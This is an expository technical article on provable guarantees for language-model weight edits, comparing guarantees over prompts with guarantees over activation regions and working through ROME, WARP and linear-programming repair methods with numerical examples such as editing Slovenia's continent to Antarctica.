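# Guaranteeing language model edits over regions of hidden activations

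## Why state an edit's guarantee over activations instead of text?

Model editing changes one specific behaviour of a trained language model, such as a fact it gives in its answers, by altering a small part of the model instead of retraining it. Developers use edits to correct mistakes and outdated facts, and sometimes to remove a capability they consider harmful. They usually check an edit by running the edited model on a sample of prompts. Some researchers want a mathematical proof that the edit holds, which a sample cannot provide. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the cases it covers, either as a set of texts or as a set of activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes from text on the way to an answer.

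### The model and the edit

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a model as a function that takes any finite string of tokens, the prompt, and returns a probability distribution over strings. To generate an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats.

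Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called an *activation*, for every token position. Within a layer, an attention step updates each position's vector using information from earlier positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then transforms each position's vector separately, using an up-projection matrix that expands the vector and a down-projection matrix that shrinks it.

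The running example comes from *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024). An unedited model completes "Slovenia belongs to the continent of" with "Europe", and the edit should make it answer "Antarctica" instead. Because the new answer is false, a model is unlikely to give it without the edit. ROME, a widely used editing method, changes the down-projection matrix of a single layer. The activation that enters this matrix at the last token of "Slovenia" is called the *key*. ROME changes the matrix so that it maps this key to a new output, which makes the model more likely to answer "Antarctica".

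An edit of this kind cuts the model into three parts. The *earlier layers* turn the prompt p into an activation e(p). The *edited layer* W transforms that activation, and the *later layers* g turn the result into scores for the possible answers:

f(p) = g(W(e(p)))

The edit changes only W. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes text classifiers in this form, with fixed blocks before and after one repaired weight matrix. For a transformer that generates text, the formula is a simplification, because some information bypasses the edited layer and still reaches the later layers.

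### Two specifications

Yan and colleagues define a successful edit over prompts. They take the set P of all prompts that ask for the continent of Slovenia, and require the edited model to give the new answer y on every one:

for every prompt p in P, f(p) = y

The alternative is to choose a set S of activations at the edited layer and require some property there:

for every activation h in S, the property holds at h

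The set S is an *activation region*. For example, S might be a ball around the key for "Slovenia", and the property might be that "Antarctica" scores higher than every rival answer. A *region guarantee* is a proof that the property holds for every vector in S, whether or not any prompt produces that vector.

A user of the model cares about the prompt version of the guarantee, and it would be the obvious one to prove if anyone could define P precisely.

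### Why sets of prompts resist proof

A guarantee over text is hard to verify partly because there are so many possible strings. The number of strings of up to n tokens grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power n. Mistral-7B, a fairly small model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^45 strings of just ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a sound verifier that treats the model as a black box, learning about it only by asking for outputs, must in the worst case query every string in the domain. If it skips one, it can't distinguish a model that misbehaves only on that string from a model that never misbehaves. At a trillion queries a second, checking every ten-token string would take more than 10^25 years.

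The bound does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, proved a claim about every six-token sequence at once in 40 seconds, for a one-layer transformer whose activations have eight entries. The same method could not settle the claim for eight tokens, and it ran past the five-minute limit on a model twice as wide with a second attention head. Even this proof about text relied on a region of vectors, because the method replaced the choice among tokens with a continuous mixture of their embeddings, which gives a region containing every real sequence.

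Agarwal and colleagues add that a large domain can become tractable if it has a symbolic description, such as a grammar. One could write a template with "Slovenia" or "the Republic of Slovenia" in one slot and a few verbs in another, and prove something about the model's output on the resulting sentences. But the template would leave out every phrasing its author had not thought of. R-U-A-Robot, a dataset of about 6,800 queries built around the question "Are you a robot?", started from such a grammar, and its makers still added queries from crowd workers and existing sources.

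Text has no natural distance that would let us reliably define P as everything *close to* one known prompt. Such a definition works tolerably for images, because a slightly changed picture is still a picture, usually of the same thing. For text, the number of changed words does not follow meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example "Do not postpone what you seek to do", which reverses its meaning when "not" is removed. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same but have no word in common. For the Slovenia edit, changing one word can produce "Slovakia belongs to the continent of", which is outside P.

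The remaining criterion is meaning itself, which is hard to define, however much computing power is available. According to Bhagat and Hovy's *What Is a Paraphrase?* (2013), strict sameness of meaning is too narrow for what linguists count as paraphrase, while approximate sameness is hard to define. The paper lists 25 kinds of change that can produce a paraphrase in the broad sense. One of them, semantic implication, allows "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to replace "Google bought YouTube", a substitution that someone editing facts would not want. When two annotators judged sample pairs, their agreement had a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If careful readers disagree about which sentences are paraphrases, then P lacks the definite boundary that a proof needs.

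Editing research works around this by testing a sample of prompts. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) describes the usual scores. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new fact is more probable than the old one, the paraphrase score repeats that check on reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score is the share of nearby facts that stay unchanged. These scores are evidence about the test prompts and prompts like them, but they don't prove anything about the rest of P.

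### What a region offers

A region such as a ball can be defined completely as the set of all activations h with ‖h − c‖ ≤ r, where c is the centre and r the radius. Checking whether an activation is in the ball only requires computing its distance from c and comparing it with r, which takes no judgement about meaning.

This is easier even though a ball contains infinitely many points and P, for any fixed prompt length, contains only finitely many. However, Uddin and colleagues prove that no finite, deterministic black-box test can certify that an edit has removed a skill throughout a continuous region. They built an edit that passed a test on a grid of 40,401 inputs, but a solver with access to the weights found an input where the skill survived, in a band 0.0006 wide between grid points. Ordinary training produced three more such cases among 160 small models with four or five inputs.

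What makes the region tractable is that both it and the computation on it have formulas, so that one calculation can settle all the points together. Take a margin, meaning the score of the wanted answer minus the score of its strongest rival, and suppose it is a linear function of the activation, a·h + b. Its lowest value on the ball is then exactly

a·c + b − r‖a‖

If that number is positive, the wanted answer wins at every point of the ball. Edits at the last layer come close to this ideal because nothing nonlinear follows them. *FORGE* (2026) edits the output layer to suppress toxic text. Once the activation is fixed, the gap between two token scores is exactly linear in the weights, so a solver can enforce a chosen gap precisely.

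For activations further from the output, a proof has to bound how fast the result of the remaining computation can change as the activation changes. Hsu and colleagues divide the margin at a repaired activation by twice such a bound, which gives the radius of a ball around it where the label provably stays the same. The median radius was 0.211 for a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT and 0.016 for one based on BERT. Methods of this kind, called provable repair, choose the new weights and obtain the proof together.

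Researchers who verify language classifiers also state guarantees over vectors instead of text. The safeNLP benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses boxes in a 30-dimensional space of sentence embeddings, and the task is to prove that a small network correctly classifies every vector in a box.

### What it costs

A region guarantee says something about the prompts in P only if the earlier layers send those prompts into S. Written out, the argument has two premises:

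1. For every p in P, the activation e(p) lies in S.
2. For every h in S, the property holds.

Together, the two premises give the property for every prompt in P. The region guarantee is only the second premise. The first is a claim about text, so it still has the difficulties of reasoning about text. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) treats this *embedding gap* as a general problem for neural networks. A proof about a network's vectors needs a separate lemma to extend it to the objects those vectors represent.

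*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways that step can fail in language. A verified region may contain few sentences or none, because only a tiny fraction of its vectors correspond to any valid sentence. It may also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. The paper's hypothetical example is a region around the question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". A language model asked to rephrase this produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the speaker is human. If the new question's vector falls in the region, the proof certifies the wrong treatment of it.

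*Coverage* is the share of an edit's intended prompts whose activations fall inside the region. A *false hit* is a prompt that should not receive the edit but whose activation falls inside the region. The proof does not establish the coverage or the number of false hits, and both are hard to guess. Yan and colleagues report that the Slovenia edit often fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia", and that text ending in "Kobe" can produce a key very similar to the one for "Michael Jordan".

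There is a further reason to expect low coverage from small regions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely give different activations at their last token. Real prompts are therefore separate points with empty space between them. Among 100,000 sampled prompts, the two closest activations in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.129 apart. A ball of radius 0.1 around any one of those activations would contain none of the other 99,999. (The sample was of general text and code, and rewordings of a single question might sit closer together.)

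Any edit with a region guarantee raises three questions: whether the property can be proved on S, whether it carries through the later layers to the model's answer, and which prompts produce activations in S. A good answer to one implies nothing about the others.

### A true guarantee that covers no prompt

For example, suppose activations have only two entries and, after the edit, the margin of "Antarctica" over its strongest rival is h₁ + h₂ − 4.5. The edit should apply to three prompts, whose activations are (5, 2), (2, 5) and (2, 2). The editor centres the region on their average, (3, 3), much as ROME averages the subject's key over several contexts, and chooses a radius of 1.

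| Prompt | Should receive the edit | Activation | Distance from centre | Inside S | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia belongs to the continent of | yes | (5, 2) | 2.24 | no | 2.5 |
| Slovenia is a country on the continent of | yes | (2, 5) | 2.24 | no | 2.5 |
| The Republic of Slovenia belongs to the continent of | yes | (2, 2) | 1.41 | no | −0.5 |
| Slovakia belongs to the continent of | no | (3.5, 3) | 0.5 | yes | 2.0 |

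By the formula for a ball, the lowest margin in S is 1.5 − √2, or about 0.09. This is positive, so every activation in S is guaranteed to lead to "Antarctica". Yet the guarantee covers none of the three Slovenia prompts. Two of them get the new answer without being covered, and the "Republic of Slovenia" prompt does not get it. The only prompt the guarantee covers is about Slovakia, so it certifies a wrong answer.

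A larger ball does not help. The margin stays positive only up to a radius of about 1.06, and the nearest Slovenia prompt is 1.41 away, so no ball around this centre can both pass the proof and contain a Slovenia prompt. The half-plane where h₁ + h₂ exceeds 4.5 would do better here because it contains two of the three Slovenia prompts, but it also contains the Slovakia prompt.

Real systems show the same tension. Casadio and colleagues found that smaller balls around sentence vectors are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences of the right class. Uddin and colleagues certified the removal of a skill from a two-layer transformer under any disturbance of the input embeddings within a radius of 0.0091. Replacing one token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times that radius.

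## How does a region at the edited layer make repair solvable?

Choosing new weights and proving that they satisfy a property over a region is harder than verification alone. A verifier looks for one bad input to a network with fixed weights. A repair method must find weights for which no bad input exists, so each candidate edit needs its own verification. The problem is to decide whether weights *exist* such that the output is acceptable *for all* inputs in the region. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places this problem in Σ₂ᴾ, a complexity class that contains NP and is built on the same "exists, then for all" pattern, if the new weights must come from a finite grid. For real-valued weights, the paper's upper bound is a larger class. The problem is only conjectured to be as hard as these upper bounds allow.

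Working methods avoid the general problem by restricting which weights may change, the shape of the region, or how much computation lies between the region and the answer.

### Repairing a list of points

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) starts with a finite list of inputs, each with linear conditions on the output, such as "the right label scores higher than every other label". The method may change the weights of only one layer. If that is the last layer, with nothing nonlinear after it, each score for a fixed input is a weighted sum in which only the weights are unknown, so every condition is a linear inequality in the weights. Linear programming, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, then finds the smallest change that meets all the conditions or proves that no change does.

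Earlier layers are harder to repair because activation functions follow them. Many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. If a weight change pushes a unit's input across zero, the unit switches on or off, which changes how the output depends on the weight. This makes repairing even one layer NP-hard. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that an earlier method, by Goldberger and colleagues, could repair only three points of an aircraft collision-avoidance network after running for a few days.

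A *decoupled network* avoids this problem by holding two copies of the weights. The activation channel runs exactly as the original network did and determines which units are on. The value channel computes the output using the same on/off pattern, whatever the sign of its own numbers. The copies start out identical, so the decoupled network initially computes the same function as the original. The repair then changes one layer of the value channel. Since this can't switch any unit on or off, the output for any fixed input is exactly linear in the changed weights, and the linear program works for every layer. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, the value channel uses the tangent line at the point the activation channel has reached, which keeps the output linear in the changed weights.

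On SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers, the method corrected the classifications of all 752 images in a set of unusually difficult photographs. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. For two of the ten layers tried, the linear program proved that no such repair exists. The repaired model is no longer an ordinary network because it has to run both channels.

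### From points to polytopes

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a triangle or a box, and its vertices are its corners. A ReLU network is a linear function of its input within any region where no unit switches on or off. A linear function on a polytope takes its highest and lowest values at vertices. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore cut the polytope along the boundaries where units switch, and impose the conditions at the vertices of every piece. Changing the value channel does not move those boundaries, so the pieces stay the same after the repair and the guarantee covers every point of the polytope.

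The paper's small example has a single input x, and the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The original network gives −0.5 at x = 0.5, and −1 at both x = 1 and x = 1.5. One unit switches at x = 1, so the output follows one straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5. Constraining the output at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 therefore keeps it within the permitted range at every point between them. Changing one weight by −0.2 satisfies these constraints, making the three outputs −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

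Constraining only the polytope's original vertices would not be enough. In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) give an example of a network whose output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3. Repairing it at the two endpoints gives outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 there, but the output at x = 2 is 0.532 because a unit switches between the endpoints. Their method returns an ordinary network instead of a decoupled one, and adds constraints that keep all the polytope's vertices on the same side of every switch. The whole polytope then lies in one linear piece, so constraining its original vertices is enough.

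In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired only one- and two-dimensional polytopes. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, they used line segments, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it. Repairing a hundred segments, which produced 16,024 vertices, took 18 seconds in the last layer and 11 minutes in the layer before it. The collision-avoidance network has five inputs, and the safety property they wanted concerns a five-dimensional polytope. Existing algorithms for finding the linear pieces did not scale beyond two dimensions on networks of that size, so they repaired ten randomly chosen two-dimensional slices, which still produced more than 150,000 vertices.

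The number of pieces and the number of vertices can both grow very quickly. For an n-dimensional polytope and a network with m units, theory suggests on the order of mⁿ pieces, and the worst case is exponential. The method of Tao and colleagues avoids cutting the polytope into pieces, but its running time still grows with the number of vertices in the original polytope. A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ vertices. Activations in BERT, a small language model by current standards, have 768 entries, so a box in that space has about 10^231 vertices. A ball has no vertices, so no finite list of them can describe it.

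### Placing the region at the edited layer

If the region lies at the input of the edited layer rather than the input of the whole network, the proof doesn't have to cover the earlier layers or their switches. If, in addition, the later layers are linear, the region stays in one piece, and there is a formula for the lowest margin over all of it.

Write the margin of the wanted answer over one rival as

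m(h) = aᵀWh + b

Here h is the activation, W is the edited matrix, and b is a constant. The margin is the wanted answer's score minus the rival's, and the vector a holds the weights that the later layers give to the edited layer's output when they compute it. For a fixed h, the margin is linear in W. Point repair requires this margin to reach a target γ.

Now take a ball of radius r around a key k. Any activation in it can be written as k + d, where the displacement d has length at most r, and

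m(k + d) = aᵀWk + b + (Wᵀa)·d

Only the last term varies within the ball. It is lowest when d points directly against the vector Wᵀa and has the full length r, and it then equals −r‖Wᵀa‖. The margin therefore reaches the target everywhere in the ball exactly when

aᵀWk + b − r‖Wᵀa‖ ≥ γ

This single inequality is equivalent to the infinitely many it replaces. If it fails, the displacement just described gives an activation in the ball where the margin is too low.

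The condition is also *convex* in W, meaning that if two matrices satisfy it, so does every weighted average of them. The first term is linear in W, and the norm ‖Wᵀa‖ is convex because the length of an average of two vectors is never more than the average of their lengths. Since r times the norm is subtracted, the left-hand side for an averaged matrix is at least the average of the two original values, so it stays at or above γ. Convexity makes the problem solvable in practice. If the objective is also convex, such as the squared size of the weight change, a solver can find the smallest acceptable edit, without getting stuck at one that is only better than its neighbours, or establish that no acceptable edit exists.

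Each alternative answer needs its own inequality. If the wanted token must score higher than every other token in a vocabulary of 32,000, each ball needs 31,999 inequalities. Balls can also cover behaviour that should stay the same, with the model's current answer as the wanted one.

For a box, let each entry hᵢ differ from kᵢ by at most sᵢ. The worst case moves every entry in the direction that lowers the margin, which gives

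aᵀWk + b − Σᵢ sᵢ|(Wᵀa)ᵢ| ≥ γ

A linear program can handle the absolute values with extra variables tᵢ, where tᵢ ≥ (Wᵀa)ᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −(Wᵀa)ᵢ. For 768 entries this takes 1,537 inequalities, compared with 10^231 vertices. Tao and Thakur (2024) use the same idea in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*. They prove that, for a linear layer whose inputs range over a box, a small set of linear constraints on the weights captures the exact upper and lower bounds of each output.

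A polytope has two forms, depending on its description. Given its vertices v₁, …, vₙ, the condition is aᵀWvⱼ + b ≥ γ for every j, which is linear in W. Given its sides, as a list of inequalities Dh ≤ e, the condition is that some vector λ with no negative entries satisfies

Dᵀλ = −Wᵀa and b − e·λ ≥ γ

The entries of λ are weights for combining the polytope's sides into a proof. Multiplying each side's inequality by its entry of λ and adding the results gives −aᵀWh ≤ e·λ for every h in the polytope, so the margin is at least b − e·λ. Linear programming duality ensures that a λ proving a margin of at least γ exists whenever the margin is at least γ throughout a non-empty polytope. The solver searches for W and λ together, without needing a list of the polytope's vertices.

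### What the ball adds in a small case

Suppose a layer has a single output, so the margin is w·h for a weight vector w. If w = (0.2, 0) and the key is k = (1, 0), the margin at the key is 0.2. The target margin is 1, so the layer needs repair.

Point repair requires w·k ≥ 1 at the key k = (1, 0), and the smallest change that achieves this gives w = (1, 0). In a ball of radius 0.5 around the key, the worst activation is (0.5, 0), and the margin there is only 0.5. Ball repair requires w·k − 0.5‖w‖ ≥ 1, and the smallest change that achieves this gives w = (2, 0). The margin at the key is now 2, and the worst margin in the ball is 2 − 1 = 1, as required.

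The weight change is 1.8 for ball repair, up from 0.8 for point repair, and it also affects activations outside the ball. At (−1, 3), the margin was −0.2 before the edit. Point repair lowers it to −1, and ball repair lowers it to −2. If that activation belongs to a prompt on another subject, ball repair disturbs it more than point repair does.

The first weight here has to be 1/(1 − r), which grows quickly with the radius r and reaches 10 at r = 0.9. At a radius of 1 no weight works, because the ball then includes the origin, where w·h is zero for every w. More generally, the margin at h = 0 equals b for any W, so editing W can't repair a ball that contains the origin unless b already meets the target.

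### Repairs in the last layer

Provable repair of transformers began at the last layer, where the later computation is simplest. In *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024) repaired the last layer of image classifiers by solving a linear program. To keep the program small, they changed only the weights of labels that occur in the repair set. In one experiment, they corrected 10,000 weather-corrupted images from 20 classes, and the proof covers only those images. On one model, DeiT, the repair took 43 minutes, lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.05 percentage points, and raised accuracy on other corrupted images from the same classes by 31 points.

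*FORGE*, the output-layer repair for toxic text, also proves its margins only at individual activations. It requires a harmless token to score at least 0.1 higher than the toxic candidates, and it uses similar constraints to preserve the model's preferred tokens at selected positions in other text. Adding one term to each of these constraints would impose the ball condition.

### WARP: one layer further back

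In April 2026, Hsu and colleagues used their method, WARP, to move the repair to the layer just before the classification head, because that layer has more weights to adjust. It has 768 × 768, whereas a head for two labels has only 2 × 768 with which to satisfy every constraint at once. An activation function lies between the two layers (ReLU in DistilBERT, tanh in BERT), so the margin is no longer linear in the edited weights.

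The method works with two lists of activations. The *repair set* contains inputs that the model gets wrong, and each must end with a margin of at least 1.0 for the right label. The *remain set* contains inputs that the model gets right, and each must keep a margin of at least 0.3. WARP replaces the true margin with a first-order approximation around the current weights:

new margin ≈ old margin + (w_y − w_c)ᵀ J ΔW h

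In this formula, ΔW is the weight change, w_y and w_c are the head's weights for the right label and its strongest rival, and J is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slope at each unit. The approximate margin is linear in ΔW, so a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, can search for a small ΔW that meets the constraints. The program may violate constraints on the repair set at a penalty, but it must satisfy those on the remain set. WARP applies the change, recomputes the slopes and solves again until every true margin in the repair set reaches 1.0.

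This is close to the decoupled network method, which also holds the slopes fixed while solving for the weights. In a decoupled network the slopes stay fixed afterwards too, so the linear formula is exact. WARP returns an ordinary network, in which units can switch as the weights change, so it has to repeat the calculation to correct the resulting error. In the experiments it needed four to six rounds.

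#### The three theorems

By the first theorem, if the procedure stops before its limit of 300 rounds, every repair sample has a margin of at least 1.0. This follows directly from the stopping rule, which requires those margins. WARP measures them on the true network, so the result does not depend on the approximation. The theorem does not establish whether the procedure will stop before that limit.

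The second theorem guarantees a margin of at least 0.3 for every remain sample, but this guarantee does depend on the approximation. The quadratic program enforces only the approximate margin, so the true margin can be slightly lower. Hsu and colleagues therefore checked the finished networks. On the sentiment task, 798 of 800 remain samples met the threshold for DistilBERT and 786 of 800 for BERT. The others were slightly below the threshold but were still classified correctly.

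The third theorem turns each repaired point into a ball. It concerns how much the scores can change when the activation moves by δ. The edited matrix W can stretch δ by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector. ReLU and tanh never increase the distance between two inputs, and the head can stretch the result by at most its own norm ‖W_c‖. With L = ‖W‖‖W_c‖, the theorem states that the label stays the same for every activation within

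gap / (2L)

of the repaired one, where the gap is the margin there after the repair. This needs only the true margin and the final weights, so it doesn't depend on the first-order approximation either.

The theorem is correct, but its proof contains a small error. The proof assumes that the gap changes by at most L‖δ‖, which is the bound on the change in the whole vector of scores. The gap is the difference between two scores, so it can change by up to √2 times as much if one falls while the other rises. Within the stated radius, gap/(2L), the gap therefore falls by at most about 71% of its starting value (√2/2). At least 29% remains, rather than the half given in the proof, so the label can't flip. The label also can't flip anywhere inside a radius of gap/(√2L), which is 41% larger.

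#### The experiments

Hsu and colleagues tested two tasks: sentiment classification (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The repair samples came from AdvGLUE, a collection of sentences altered to fool classifiers. The remain samples were Yelp reviews for the first task and training examples for the second. Before the repair, they fine-tuned the model for a few steps, which made the margins more responsive to changes in the layer. They defined all the test sets relative to this fine-tuned model.

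| Task and model | Samples repaired | Remain samples with margin at least 0.3 | Median certified radius | Multiple of the radius at which random testing first flips the label (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 108 of 108 | 798 of 800 | 0.211 | 25 |
| SST-2, BERT | 105 of 105 | 786 of 800 | 0.016 | 400 |
| RTE, DistilBERT | 47 of 47 | 200 of 200 | 0.305 | 25 |
| RTE, BERT | 50 of 50 | 200 of 200 | 0.028 | 250 |

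The baselines were full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix and was applied to the same layer as WARP. Full fine-tuning also corrected every repair sample, while LoRA corrected between 46% and 92%. On 1,207 new adversarial sentences for the sentiment task, DistilBERT repaired with WARP was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for LoRA, 50.2% for full fine-tuning and 22.3% for the original model. WARP also came first in the other three settings, by smaller margins. Hsu and colleagues attribute WARP's lead to its optimisation method and say that LoRA had the same number of free parameters, 3,072. But by their formula, each round of WARP has only 1,536, so the two were not matched exactly.

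The repair guaranteed a margin for 800 listed reviews, but it caused errors on others. The repaired DistilBERT misclassified 8.6% of a separate set of 2,000 reviews that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly. LoRA did much better on this measure. The repair's loss on RTE was 16.2%.

A larger remain set reduces this damage but shrinks the certified balls. With 50 remain samples, the DistilBERT sentiment model had a median radius of 0.305 and classified only 52.9% of the held-out reviews correctly. With 2,400 samples, the median radius fell to 0.138 and accuracy rose to 95.8%.

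To test how conservative the certified radius is, Hsu and colleagues drew 1,000 random displacements from larger and larger balls around each repaired activation and recorded the distance at which the label first flipped. For DistilBERT this was typically 25 times the certified radius, and they conclude that the true robustness is substantially greater than the guarantee. But random testing overstates the difference, because in 768 dimensions even the best-aligned of 1,000 random displacements has only about 12% of its length along the worst direction. If the margin were perfectly linear and L exact, the first flip in random testing would come at around 17 times gap/(2L). The DistilBERT result is therefore compatible with a certified radius close to the true one. For BERT, the multiples of 250 and 400 do suggest a loose bound.

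BERT's radii are also more than ten times smaller, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to the larger weight changes that BERT needed. The repair can't be the only cause, because the spectral norm of BERT's layer was already 13.4 before any fine-tuning or repair, compared with 1.5 or less for DistilBERT.

WARP's quadratic program constrains only points, and the radius of the ball around each point depends on the final margins and norms. Ball repair fixes the radius beforehand, which requires larger weight changes. Whether a reworded sentence's activation falls within 0.2 of a repaired one is a separate question that has to be tested empirically.

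### What the gain depends on

The shape of the region matters even when everything after it is linear. A box that extends by r in every direction contains the ball of radius r, but its corners are √768, or about 28, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The box subtracts r times the sum of the absolute entries of Wᵀa from the margin, while the ball subtracts r times the length of Wᵀa. If the entries are of similar size, the box subtracts about 28 times as much. If one entry dominates, as in the small example above, the two subtract about the same amount. A half-space imposes an even stricter condition. It extends without limit along its boundary, so the margin must not change in those directions, which means Wᵀa must be a multiple of the vector perpendicular to the boundary.

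Computation after the edited layer makes the bounds looser. If the later layers are linear, the ball condition uses the exact vector Wᵀa, but with even one activation function in between, WARP uses the product of two norms instead. This product is looser because each norm is computed for the worst direction of its own matrix, and the output of one matrix need not point in the worst direction for the next.

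Tao and Thakur handle later layers by passing a box through them one at a time. After the first edited layer, they freeze the weights and let only the biases change, because otherwise the constraints would contain products of unknowns. They also replace the lower bound of each ReLU with a straight line. The result is still a linear program. Any edit it returns is valid, but it can miss other valid edits. On 423 repair problems from a 2022 verification competition, their method succeeded on all of them within a ten-minute limit, while the better of two methods that combined fine-tuning with a verifier succeeded on 185. To reach models as large as BERT, they restrict the edit to the last few layers.

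The layer that is easiest to certify is not always the best one to edit. *FORGE* compares its certified output-layer repair with a second method that edits MLP layers between 28% and 67% of the way through the model and gives no margin certificate. On Qwen2.5-3B, the certified repair reduced measured gender bias by 88%, compared with 78% for the uncertified edit. On Llama-3.2-3B, the certified repair reduced it by only 70%, compared with 99% for the uncertified edit, with a similar effect on general language ability. Many nonlinear layers, including attention, follow an edit at that depth, so the exact formulas for balls and boxes no longer apply to the model's answer.

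## What does a rank-one weight edit do to keys near its own?

Provable repair methods choose weights that satisfy conditions over a list of points or a region. ROME, the method behind the Slovenia edit, imposes a condition at only one key and computes the new matrix with a short formula. Because a matrix acts linearly, another short formula gives the edit's exact effect on every other key.

### The matrix as a store of facts

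Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, after studying where a model recalls facts. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's embeddings, so the model usually stopped giving the right answer. They then restored clean activations one at a time. Over 1,000 statements, restoring the output of a middle-layer MLP block at the subject's last token raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with only 1.6 points for attention outputs at that token.

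They concluded that these MLP blocks take in a vector representing the subject and return a vector encoding facts about it. They therefore treated the down-projection matrix W as a *linear associative memory*, which stores pairs of keys and values. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, the memory should satisfy WK ≈ V. The key for "Slovenia" would then retrieve a value that encodes its continent, among other facts. Such a memory returns a vector for every key, even one that nobody stored, and Yan and colleagues show that this vector is a weighted sum of the stored values.

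To insert a new fact, ROME needs a key k\* and a value v\*. The activation at "Slovenia" depends on the text before it, so Meng and colleagues generate 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, put each one in front of the subject, and average the resulting activations to get k\*. For v\*, they search for an MLP output that makes "Antarctica" likely after the prompt, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Slovenia is a". ROME then replaces W with

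Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C = KKᵀ describes how keys usually vary, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Ŵ maps k\* exactly to v\*. Of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ changes the outputs at the sampled keys least, measured by the sum of squared changes.

### The effect on any other key

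Multiplying the new matrix by an arbitrary key k gives

Ŵk = Wk + b(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where b(k) = kᵀC⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The numerator of b(k) is the *whitened similarity* of k and k\*, which is their inner product after correcting for how keys usually vary. The denominator is the whitened similarity of k\* with itself. The edit moves every key's output along the same line, and b(k) is the fraction of the full edit applied to the output for k. The output changes by the full edit when b(k) is 1, stays the same when it is 0, and moves in the opposite direction when it is negative.

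This formula is exact. Since b is linear and k\* is the average key over the 50 contexts, their average share is exactly 1, but a single prompt about Slovenia can receive more or less than the full edit.

At a point k\* + d in a ball of radius r around k\*, the share is

b(k\* + d) = 1 + dᵀC⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

As with the margin, the extremes come from displacements directly along or against C⁻¹k\*, so b takes every value in the range

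1 ± r‖C⁻¹k\*‖ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

This is a region guarantee about the share of the edit that each key receives. If the later layers were linear and the full edit raised the margin of "Antarctica" by 10 points, a lowest share of 0.8 would guarantee a rise of at least 8 points for every key in the ball. For any C, the range is at least as wide as 1 ± r/‖k\*‖, because k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\* is at most ‖k\*‖‖C⁻¹k\*‖. Keeping every share within 20% of the full edit therefore requires a radius of at most 20% of the length of k\*.

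### How far the edit reaches

If C is the identity matrix and k\* = (3, 4), then k\*ᵀk\* = 25 and b(k) = (3k₁ + 4k₂)/25. In a ball of radius 1 around k\*, b lies between 1 − 5/25 = 0.8 and 1 + 5/25 = 1.2. The table also gives the shares for a second matrix, under which the first entry of a key usually varies three times as much as the second.

| Key | Distance from k\* | Share with C = I | Share with C = diag(9, 1) |
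|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| (10, 0) | 8.1 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| (10, −5) | 11.4 | 0.4 | −0.98 |
| (40, −25) | 47.0 | 0.8 | −5.10 |

The key (6, 8) is far outside the ball but gets twice the edit. With C = I, the distant key (10, −5) gets 0.4 of the edit, and (40, −25) gets as much as the least affected key in the ball. A key's share of the edit depends only on how far the key extends in the direction C⁻¹k\*, so moving the key at right angles to that direction doesn't change its share.

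The keys that receive at least a share t of the edit therefore form a half-space. With C = I and t = 0.8, this half-space consists of all keys with 3k₁ + 4k₂ ≥ 20. Keys in the opposite half-space, where b(k) ≤ −t, receive at least the same share in the reverse direction. Keys in the slab between the two half-spaces are affected less.

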